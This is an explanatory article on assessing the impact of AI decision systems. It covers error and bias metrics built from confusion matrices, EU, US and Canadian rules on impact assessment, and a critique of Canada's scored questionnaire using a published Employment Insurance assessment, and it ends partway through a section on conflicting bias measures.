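# Impact assessment of AI systems before and after deployment

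## What an AI impact assessment is and when one is required

An AI impact assessment is a structured inquiry into what an AI system does, or is likely to do, to the people it affects. It helps an organization decide whether to buy, launch, change or switch off the system. Public agencies, employers, banks and insurers carry out these assessments, mostly for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. The method comes from environmental law by way of privacy law, and lawmakers have only recently begun to write versions of it into rules on automated decisions.

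In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a city welfare office receives 1,000 applications for income support each month and has enough staff to check 150 of them closely. It buys a system that scores each application by how likely it is to contain incorrect information, and staff investigate the 150 with the highest scores.

Before launch, an assessor would probably start with what the score predicts. The developer (the organisation that builds the system) may have trained it on proven fraud, on honest mistakes in the form, or on the cases that investigators chose to open in the past, and these differ greatly as grounds for investigating a family. The assessor would also compare the developer's data with the applications received by the deployer (the organisation that uses the system on people), which here is the office. Its applicants may be younger or poorer than those in the training data.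 Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and it can make a model less accurate than it was in testing. The assessor would then ask about the office's procedures, including whether a family's payment stops during an investigation and whether a caseworker has the authority and time to overrule a high score. The assessor would also check whether the system flags people more often because of a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination.

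After launch, the assessor can replace some guesses with counts: how many investigations found anything, how many people complained and how many of them won. The office may also have changed how it uses the system. Caseworkers who were supposed to read the file may have begun to trust the score instead, or a manager may have started using it to reject applications outright, a use nobody assessed. Researchers call an evaluation sociotechnical when it covers the people, procedures and institutions around a system as well as the system itself.

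### Assessment, audit and model evaluation

A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of test cases, for instance how well the welfare score matches the results of past investigations. An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ideally by someone independent of it. An impact assessment can draw on both, but it must also examine how the system affects people. The welfare model could rank past cases well in an evaluation, and the office could pass an audit by following its own procedure, yet the system could still do serious harm if every false alarm left a household without money for six weeks.

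Assessments are named inconsistently, so the name is a poor guide to what one covers. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, which is narrower than most assessments called audits elsewhere. The evidence an assessment uses is usually more informative than its name. A documentation-based assessment uses written answers about the system, its purpose and its safeguards, as in the Canadian federal government's questionnaire. A metric-based assessment uses quantities computed from the system's outputs or from the outcomes that follow.

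Written answers can be given before any data exist, and they can cover matters that can't be expressed as numbers, such as whether an applicant will understand the letter she gets. But someone can sincerely write "we have taken steps to prevent bias" about a system that flags one group twice as often as another. Measurement would reveal that difference, but only for the groups and kinds of error that someone thought to measure.

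### Counting errors: the confusion matrix

Most of the metrics in this field come from one small table, the confusion matrix, which sets a system's outputs against the truth. "Positive" here means only that the system flagged the case. For the welfare office, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applications really do contain an error:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application contains an error | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
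| Application is correct | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the property in question, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The selection rate, the share that receives a given output, is 150 in 1,000, or 15%. The system gets 870 applications right, an accuracy of 87%, which is lower than the 90% it would reach by flagging nobody.

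Readers of an assessment are most likely to misunderstand false alarms, because the same 90 wrongly flagged people can be reported accurately in several ways. The false positive rate is their share of the 900 people who should not have been flagged, or 10%. The false discovery rate is their share of the 150 people who were flagged, or 60%. The false positive share is their share of the whole group of 1,000, or 9%. An office that wanted to look good would report 9% or 10%, but a family under investigation would care more about the 60%, since that is the chance that a flagged application is in fact correct.

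To look for bias, an assessor draws the table once for each group and compares the results. The simplest comparison is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group, usually the one with the highest rate. If a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact.

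The welfare office learns the truth only about the applications it investigates. It cannot tell how many of the other 850 contain errors (40) and how many are correct (810) unless staff also check a random sample of them. Without that sample, the office can compute the false discovery rate and the false positive share, but not the false positive rate or the base rate.

### From environmental statements to the 2018 proposal

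Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency that proposes a project must evaluate its effect on the human environment in an environmental impact statement. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to automated decisions in government. They argued that impact statements had made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and had informed the public about difficult science, although the statements had by no means solved environmental degradation.

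Privacy law offered a closer model in the data protection impact assessment, which Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires for risky uses of personal data. An organisation that finds a high risk must consult its data protection authority. The requirement covers companies as well as public bodies, whereas the proposal by Reisman and colleagues covers only public bodies. But they thought the procedure was too private, because organisations do not share the results with the public and there is no built-in review by outside researchers.

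The proposed alternative begins before an agency commits to a system. The agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", then discloses each existing or proposed system, with its purpose, reach and timetable. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public can then comment. Anyone who believes the agency concealed a system or assessed it badly can take the matter to an oversight body or to court. The agency repeats the process regularly, for example every two years, with a light update if little has changed.

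If the definition of a system that needs assessment is too broad, an agency has to assess its spell-checker. If it covers only systems that profile individuals, it misses predictive policing tools that score places, which can affect communities just as unequally. Reisman and colleagues also expected vendors to claim trade secrecy, but argued that a system's existence, its purpose and the results of the agency's own assessment are unlikely to be commercially valuable secrets. They wanted contracts to require vendors to waive trade secrecy over tests of performance and disparate impact.

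Reisman and colleagues use New Orleans as a cautionary example. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the city's police department free of charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After reporters exposed the predictive policing system, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues suggest that an impact assessment would have led to closer review and possibly rejection, but this is a guess, since the system was never assessed. The case does support the narrower point that a duty to assess has to apply to deployment, because one that applies only to purchases will miss systems acquired as gifts or through grants.

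### The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act turned part of this into law. *Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. The duty also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The law firm Freshfields explains that it doesn't cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. A private company that screens job applicants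 for itself is also exempt, even though the Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. Article 27 applies to the welfare office, a public body, if its scoring system counts as high-risk.

The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and states how long and how often it will do so. It identifies the groups of people the system is likely to affect in that setting and, using information from the provider (the Act's word for a developer), the specific risks of harm to them. It also describes the human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

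None of the six elements Article 27 requires is a number, so a deployer could comply without computing any error rates, although the developer's information may contain some. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed one obstacle to measurement. It lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the provision expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems do have such an obligation, so the Act leaves bias testing mainly to the developer, which knows less than the welfare office about the people the office serves.

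The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also postponed the duties for systems covered by Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service on 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For example, a welfare office that launches its system in November 2027 would have almost three years to comply, while a bank that launches a credit score that month would have no deadline unless it significantly changed the design.

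The European Union has loosened the link between Article 27 and privacy law. In the original wording, where a data protection impact assessment already met some of the obligations, the rights assessment was to "complement" it. The amended wording lets the deployer cross-refer to the data protection assessment or paste in the relevant parts. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the rights assessment, which had been under pressure, but warns that the cross-reference could become a shortcut that narrows it to data protection risks. Deployers may use the shortcut only where the earlier document already meets the obligation. The worry still seems reasonable, because a data protection assessment of the welfare system might deal at length with who can see an applicant's bank statements and hardly at all with the six weeks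 without money.

Much will depend on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to supply. The European Commission has put a draft out for comment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Mantelero (2026) offers one possible method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for EU-funded researchers that is marked as not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the method grades likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. This prevents a strong result on privacy from cancelling out a bad one on discrimination.

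Article 27 keeps the 2018 proposal's self-assessment before first use and extends it to some private firms. Instead of renewing the assessment every two years, deployers must update it whenever they themselves judge that something has changed. The article drops the comment period, the researchers' access and the right to challenge a poor assessment, although deployers must describe how people can complain about the system. Deployers send the completed questionnaire to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. Public access depends on separate rules, under which public authorities are to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database.

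### Federal and state duties in the United States

The clearest federal duty applies to the government itself. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which required agencies to complete an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to implement this requirement, and to begin testing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterward. The memorandum did not prescribe a particular metric or apply to private companies.

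Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The legislature removed the impact assessment requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), so older guides that list Colorado among the places with a compulsory assessment are out of date.

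The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) retains duties to inform people and let them object. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must notify people that automated technology will materially influence a decision about, for example, their job, loan, insurance or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and may not default to the system's output.

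Colorado made nearly the opposite choice from Europe. It dropped the assessment but kept an individual appeal, similar to the right of challenge in the 2018 proposal. An appeal can correct one wrong decision, but no applicant can tell from her own letter that a system rejects people like her at twice the usual rate. The law also has wide exemptions, including one for fraud prevention, so it might not cover the welfare office's system at all. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the law exempts many likely users of such technology and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

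The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. The Colorado Department of Law filed a draft on 11 August 2026, and its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

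Other states mostly regulate employers, usually by requiring notices. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two of these laws. In Illinois, since 1 January 2026, an employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect or if it fails to tell employees about the use. The state has postponed its rules on what the notice must contain. From 1 October 2027, Connecticut's law will require notices but no bias audit, though courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Neither law requires measurement, but both give a prudent employer some reason to measure, because it is hard to avoid or rebut a finding of discriminatory effect without figures.

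California has gone further than neighbouring states on assessment. Its privacy regulations, approved in September 2025, require businesses to complete a risk assessment before using automated technology for significant decisions about people, and to send summary information to the privacy regulator. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that were already under way.

### The ISO/IEC 42005 standard

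Organisations with no legal duty to assess impacts, or only a vague one, can use ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard published in May 2025. It gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals and society, including when to do the assessment, whom to involve, what to record and when to repeat it. It sets no pass mark for any metric. It matters in practice mostly because of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, under which organisations can have their management of AI certified. Certification requires a process for assessing impacts, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains what that process might look like.

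The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026. Only New York City's law requires a private deployer to obtain a specified measurement and publish it.

| Rule | Who is bound | From when | Metric required? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for public authorities' older systems | No | Sent to the regulator; public authorities enter a summary in an EU database |
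| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | April 2026 | Testing, but no set metric | Public inventory of AI uses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of technology that materially influences major decisions | 1 January 2027, barring a court delay | No, and no impact assessment | Notices and explanations to individuals |
| California privacy regulations | Larger businesses that automate significant decisions | 2026; end of 2027 for existing uses | No | Summary information to the regulator |
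| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | 1 January 2026 | No, but discriminatory effects are unlawful | Notice to employees |
| Connecticut SB5 | Employers | 1 October 2027 | No | Notice to applicants and employees |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers with automated hiring or promotion tools | July 2023 | Yes, in a yearly independent audit | Yes, a summary on the employer's website |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody (voluntary) | May 2025 | No | The organisation decides |

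## Describing the system and grading its risk by questionnaire

Before grading a system, an assessor has to settle what the system is, what it replaces, which decision it informs and who is subject to that decision. An organisation can make a risky system look harmless by answering these questions narrowly. The welfare office might describe its score as a tool for sorting files, so that the decision appears to affect only how staff spend their time, or as a way of choosing which families to investigate. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second leads an assessor to ask how an investigation affects a family.

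The Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in March 2019, has applied to new systems since April 2020, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments covered by the directive must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which grades each system on a four-level scale.

### Which systems count

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five tests, and a system must meet all of them:

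- A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions qualify, but the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, does not.
- The department developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020.
- It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production, meaning that its outputs affect real clients. A live pilot counts.

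Under the third test, a system is in scope if it supports the decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final choice. Showing the officer a score or summary is enough. The guide's examples of administrative decisions include launching an investigation into someone's conduct. A Canadian federal department using the welfare office's system would therefore not be exempt from the directive just because a human approves every payment.

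The fourth test depends on what the system does, regardless of its technology. A system that sorts applications by a machine-calculated measure of complexity is in scope, but one that sorts them by age or province under a clear legal rule is not. A set of hand-written rules can therefore need an assessment even though a generative AI tool that summarises news articles does not. This largely solves the spell-checker problem that Reisman and colleagues raised.

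A department must treat an existing system as new if it uses the system for a different population of clients or a different service. Retraining the model doesn't make the system new unless it significantly affects how the system functions. That exception is reasonable, but a department can hardly know whether it applies without comparing the model's outputs before and after retraining.

The description ends with what the system replaces. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on how well the existing service performs, whether clients or auditors have complained about it, and whether the department considered alternatives without automation. It also includes questions on what share of clients the system will cover and how badly someone could be hurt by being wrongly included or overlooked. The welfare office's system covers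 all 1,000 applicants because it scores them all, although only 150 would notice. In the earlier example, 40% of the office's investigations find an error. By that measure, the system is an improvement if caseworkers choosing files by experience used to find errors in 20%, but the office is paying for a worse result if they found errors in 45%.

### The questions and when departments answer them

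The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, gives each risk area a maximum score:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automation, clients, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
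| System (capabilities, developer, accountability) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (explainability, learning in use, protected characteristics) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (type of decision) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (effects on people, how long they last, whether they can be reversed) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, sources, security, bias) | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The weights are policy choices, and some are debatable. Data carries slightly more weight than impact, so a system that draws harmless conclusions from many sensitive databases could score higher than one that makes harsh decisions from a single simple file.

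A department completes the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, when the result can still affect what it builds. The department completes it again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers describe what the team built. It then publishes the second version in English and French on the government's open data website. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule it chooses, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

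The department answers the questions about its own system. The Secretariat recommends that departments use a team with several kinds of expertise, requires them to consult lawyers, and tells them to be ready to show documentary evidence on request.

### Working out the score

The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. The mitigation questions, which cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, produce a separate score. Its maximum was 75 in October 2025 and is 77 in the version of May 2026. If a project earns at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which sets the level:

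| Level | Impact | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose a project has a raw score of 96. That is 56.8% of 169, so it starts at Level III. To get the 15% deduction, it needs at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, which is 61.6, or 62 in whole points. The deduction lowers its score to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, which is 48.3% of 169, and moves it to Level II. In October 2025, when the maximum mitigation score was 75, the threshold was 60, so a project with 60 points would have qualified then but not now.

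The deduction is all or nothing, so a project with 61 mitigation points gets the same treatment as a project with none, and points above 62 bring no further benefit. The deduction changes the level only for projects near the bottom of a band, which at the boundary between Levels II and III means raw scores of roughly 87 to 99. A project with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III even with every mitigation point available.

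One more "yes" can therefore matter a great deal to a department just above the boundary, and many of the mitigation questions are only about whether a process exists. Under the October 2025 version, consultation was worth 10 of the 75 points, so a department could reach the threshold without consulting anyone. Some of the other points are for good record-keeping, such as a log of changes to the model. A log helps an investigator find out later what went wrong, but it doesn't reduce the harm of a wrongly refused benefit, so it is odd that it can lower the system's impact level.

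### What the level requires

At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the level. The table shows the main ones in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages, ethnic backgrounds and abilities.

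| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, with published findings | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
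| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring. An earlier consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed requiring notice to clients and training for staff even at Level I, and approval by an assistant deputy minister at the two lower levels. It also proposed that departments record complaints and cases where staff overrule the system.

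The biggest step in the table is between Levels II and III. In the worked example, the 62nd mitigation point removes the requirement that a human make the final decision. That is a large change to depend on one answer, since the percentages are only a rough guide to harm.

### Unknown answers

A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team that isn't sure whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But it can understate the risk on risk questions, where the lowest score goes to the least risky answer. For example, a team that doesn't know how long the effects of a wrong decision last would have to record them as brief.

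Unknown answers can lower a project's score enough to change its level. If a project would score 96 with full information but the team doesn't know the answers to questions worth 12 points, it scores 84, which is 49.7%, or Level II, even without mitigation. The instruction thus gives departments an incentive not to investigate, and the incentive is strongest for questions that take real work to answer, such as those about how the system affects particular groups.

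There is some case for this rule at the design stage, when an honest team still has many unknowns. Scoring each one as the highest risk might put a large share of new projects at Level III or IV before anyone has built anything. The case is much weaker for the second assessment, which describes a finished system. Scoring unknowns as the highest risk would probably work better there, because it would give the team a reason to find the answers.

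The revised questions address part of the problem. A department can now answer "unsure" when asked whether its training data represent its clients, or whether biases in those data could lead to discrimination, but it must explain why. Readers can then see what the department doesn't know, even if the grade doesn't reflect it.

### The Employment Insurance model

One published example of these forms, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a model meant to reduce a backlog in Employment Insurance, Canada's federal unemployment benefit. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a corrected record from an employer, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. This has produced about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained the model on past claims. It is a random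 forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change and give officers the rest.

The department used version 0.10.0 of the tool, which predates the 2025 revision and has fewer questions about bias. The project received a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, with no deduction, and was rated Level I. It did not need expert review, notice to clients or Gender-based Analysis Plus.

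The form prints the points beside each answer, so a reader can check the arithmetic, which is correct. Questions about data produced 18 of the 30 points, including four for using personal information and four for combining several sources. The questions about effects on people's rights, equality and dignity, health, and economic interests produced one point each, because the department chose "little to no impact" for all of them.

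It gave weak reasons for those choices. It answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. Two of the questions were why the system would have little effect on people's rights and why it would have little effect on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, but the paragraph mentions neither subject. It used a second paragraph, also about officers' work, to explain why the effects on health and on ecosystems would both be small.

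Two of the department's answers also contradict each other, so one is presumably wrong. In the risk questions, it said the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four points. In the mitigation questions, it said the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other system, which earned a point. The mitigation point made no difference here, but it could have changed the level of a project near the threshold.

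The department reports only one performance figure, that the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims whose benefit would stay the same. This could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, or that 90% of the claims it puts in the "no change" group belong there, a false discovery rate of 10%. On the second reading, for every 100,000 claims the department closed, 10,000 would have changed if an officer had recalculated them. The department says the worst case is a person who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. Neither reading shows how often that happens, and the form gives no sample size, test data or results by group.

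The department describes a safeguard that could supply the answer. Staff make random manual checks of claims that the model predicts will stay the same, much like the random sample the welfare office would need to find the errors it misses. The results of those checks would be more useful than the rest of the form, but the form doesn't include them. Officers also recalculate a claim if the person asks about it, but Level I required no notice, and a person who doesn't know that a model closed the case has little reason to ask.

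The department answered that it had a documented process for testing its data for bias, which earned two points, and that the process was not public. It had consulted no one outside the federal government. Level I may still be the right grade, because the money at stake in each claim could be small and the checks may catch most errors. But a reader has to trust the department about this.

The 2025 questions would have made this form harder to write. A department must now state whether it has assessed performance for clients who differ in gender, age, race, language or disability, and whether it found differences. It must state whether any variable could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity, and describe the metrics it used to deal with bias. It must also explain how it arrived at each impact rating. However, the wording does not require it to publish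 the resulting numbers, and it could probably still satisfy most of the questions with a general paragraph.

### How many assessments departments have published

The government's open data website, the Open Government Portal, has assessments for systems including a border app that uses facial recognition, a project on visitor records, a staffing pilot, and tools for processing privately sponsored refugee applications. But there seem to be few assessments compared with the number of systems in use.

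In November 2025 the government published its first AI Register, a list of systems across federal institutions. It compiled the list from existing sources, including published impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, and called it an early version for gathering feedback. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 entries from 42 organisations. They recorded who used each system, who built it and what data it drew on, then coded what the descriptions revealed about human discretion, office procedure and uncertainty.

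They found few signs of completed assessments among the entries. They also cite a tracker kept by the Starling Centre at Western University in Ontario, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had published government assessments.

The 4% is not a compliance rate, because many tools need no assessment. Some don't contribute to administrative decisions, and departments acquired others before April 2020. In the register, 44% of the systems were still in development, so even those in scope might not have needed a published assessment yet. Calculating compliance would require knowing which systems the directive covers, and departments decide that themselves. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that some systems lack a published assessment they need.

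The register's descriptions make that hard to check. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, but such systems can still affect the public. Employees use the Employment Insurance model, for example, and its mistakes fall on claimants. Almost a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. Das and colleagues single out a border agency tool that flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook, a tool for processing visa applications, doesn't appear in the register by name.

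Das and colleagues conclude that the register risks turning accountability into a compliance exercise, but their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. They read descriptions and did not examine the systems or interview the people who run them, so they can show what departments left out of the public register but not what departments know or do internally.

### The case for questionnaires

The criticism so far is mostly about questionnaires as evidence. They are easier to defend as a way of making people think early. A team can fill one in before it has any data or a signed contract, when the plan is still easy to change. To complete the form, someone has to ask whether a wrong decision can be reversed, who will hear appeals, and whether the office could solve its problem without automation. A questionnaire is also cheap enough to use on every system, so it can help decide which ones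 deserve an expensive test.

There is some evidence that completing an impact assessment changes how people see a system's risks. In 2023 Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari studied 38 students in a university course on AI ethics. Working in teams, the students played roles such as product manager or machine learning scientist and completed one of three existing impact assessments for an imagined generative AI system. Afterwards, some students saw the system's risks differently, or put more responsibility on AI experts for dealing with them. They also criticised the forms' format and content and doubted that the exercise would prevent much harm. The evidence is modest because the students had no deadline to meet or product to defend, and the study measured their views of the risks, which are easier to change than a system that a department has already bought.

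Unlike an open discussion, a scored questionnaire also lets a central office compare a benefits model and a border app on one scale and see which should get attention first. But this works only if different teams grade alike, and much of the Canadian score depends on whether someone considers an effect "moderate" or "high". The government could test this fairly cheaply by having two teams grade the same system and comparing the levels. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable either. An earlier version of the questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the Secretariat's team regards the tool as a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

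The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment is a questionnaire meant to guide a discussion about which rights an algorithm affects and what to do about them. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it in 2021, and public bodies applied it to 15 of their algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to the university's Centre for Digital Humanities. It doesn't add up points, which avoids false precision and leaves no threshold to aim for, but gives an official with 50 systems and two reviewers less help in deciding which ones to review.

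Canada could keep its scale and still fix much of what went wrong in the Employment Insurance form. By the second assessment, the department has a finished system and, if it has followed the directive, a process for testing it. The form could then require the four counts of the confusion matrix, for clients overall and for each group large enough to measure, along with the date and size of the test. Departments could add these in an afternoon if they had done the testing, but would otherwise have to leave the boxes empty.

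## Choosing and computing measures of bias

An assessor can compute several measures of bias from the four counts in each group's confusion matrix. These measures often give conflicting results, and the same system can appear harsher on one group by one measure and harsher on another group by a different measure. The assessor has to choose the measure that suits the decision, and that choice depends mostly on how being flagged affects a person.

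### One system, two groups

Suppose the welfare office's system scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. 20% of the applications in group A contain an error, compared with 10% in group B. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the applications with errors and 10% of those without.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): flagged, with an error | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives (FN): not flagged, with an error | 40 | 20 |
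| False positives (FP): flagged, but correct | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives (TN): not flagged, and correct | 720 | 810 |

Each of the usual measures combines these counts differently and addresses a different complaint:

| Measure | Formula | Complaint it addresses | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | "The system picks out people like me more often, or less often." | 24% | 17% |
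| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate / the highest group's | "The gap between our groups is too large." | 1 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | "Honest people in my group run a higher risk of a false alarm." | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | "The system overlooks more of the people in my group whom it should find." | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | "When the system flags one of us, it is more often wrong." | 33% | 53% |
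| False positive share | FP / everyone | "My community puts up with more pointless investigations." | 8% | 9% |
| Calibration | Of the people with a given score, the share who truly have the property | "The same score means something different for us." | Needs the scores | Needs the scores |

People in each group can truthfully object to the system, because it flags group A far more often and most of its flags in group B are mistakes. The office can truthfully reply that an honest applicant has the same 10% risk of being flagged in either group.

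Calibration concerns the scores, before anyone sets a cutoff. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the property being predicted, regardless of their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the scores to match actual rates, so that about 30% of the people in each group who score 30% have the property. A score that is twice the true rate for everyone meets Chouldechova's definition but not this stricter one.

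Good calibration does not guarantee equal false discovery rates across groups. Suppose the office flags everyone who scores above 50%, and that the flagged people in group A all scored 90% while those in group B all scored 60%. If the scores are well calibrated, 10% of the flags in group A and 40% of those in group B are mistaken. The rates differ because the flagged people in group B scored closer to the threshold, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups.

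Technical reports often use other names for equality on these measures. "Statistical parity" or "demographic parity" means equal selection rates, "predictive parity" means equal false discovery rates, and "error rate balance" or "equalized odds" means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

### Which outcome to count

The impact ratio should compare how often each group gets the outcome people want. In the example, a flag from the welfare office starts an investigation, so people want not to be flagged. That is the outcome for 76% of group A and 83% of group B. The ratio is 0.92, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, and group A is worse off. Dividing the flag rates instead gives 17% over 24%, or 0.71, which is below the threshold. If a flag were an invitation to a job interview, this second ratio would be the right one, and it would suggest adverse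 impact on group B.

The choice matters even more when flags are rare. If a system flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of flag rates is 0.5, but the ratio of the rates at which people are left alone is 0.99. If the assessor counts the people left alone, a system that flags no more than 20% of any group always passes the four-fifths rule, because at least 80% of every group gets the good outcome. A fraud detector within that limit would pass even if it investigated one group ten times as often as another.

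The difference between the two rates avoids this problem, since it is 7 percentage points whichever outcome the assessor counts. However, it does not show how large the gap is relative to the rates themselves. A 7-point gap between 1% and 8% is an eightfold difference in risk, while the same gap between 50% and 57% is modest. An assessment of a punitive system should therefore report both selection rates.

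### Why the measures conflict

The office might want to fix group B's false discovery rate without disturbing anything else. Simple algebra shows why it can't.

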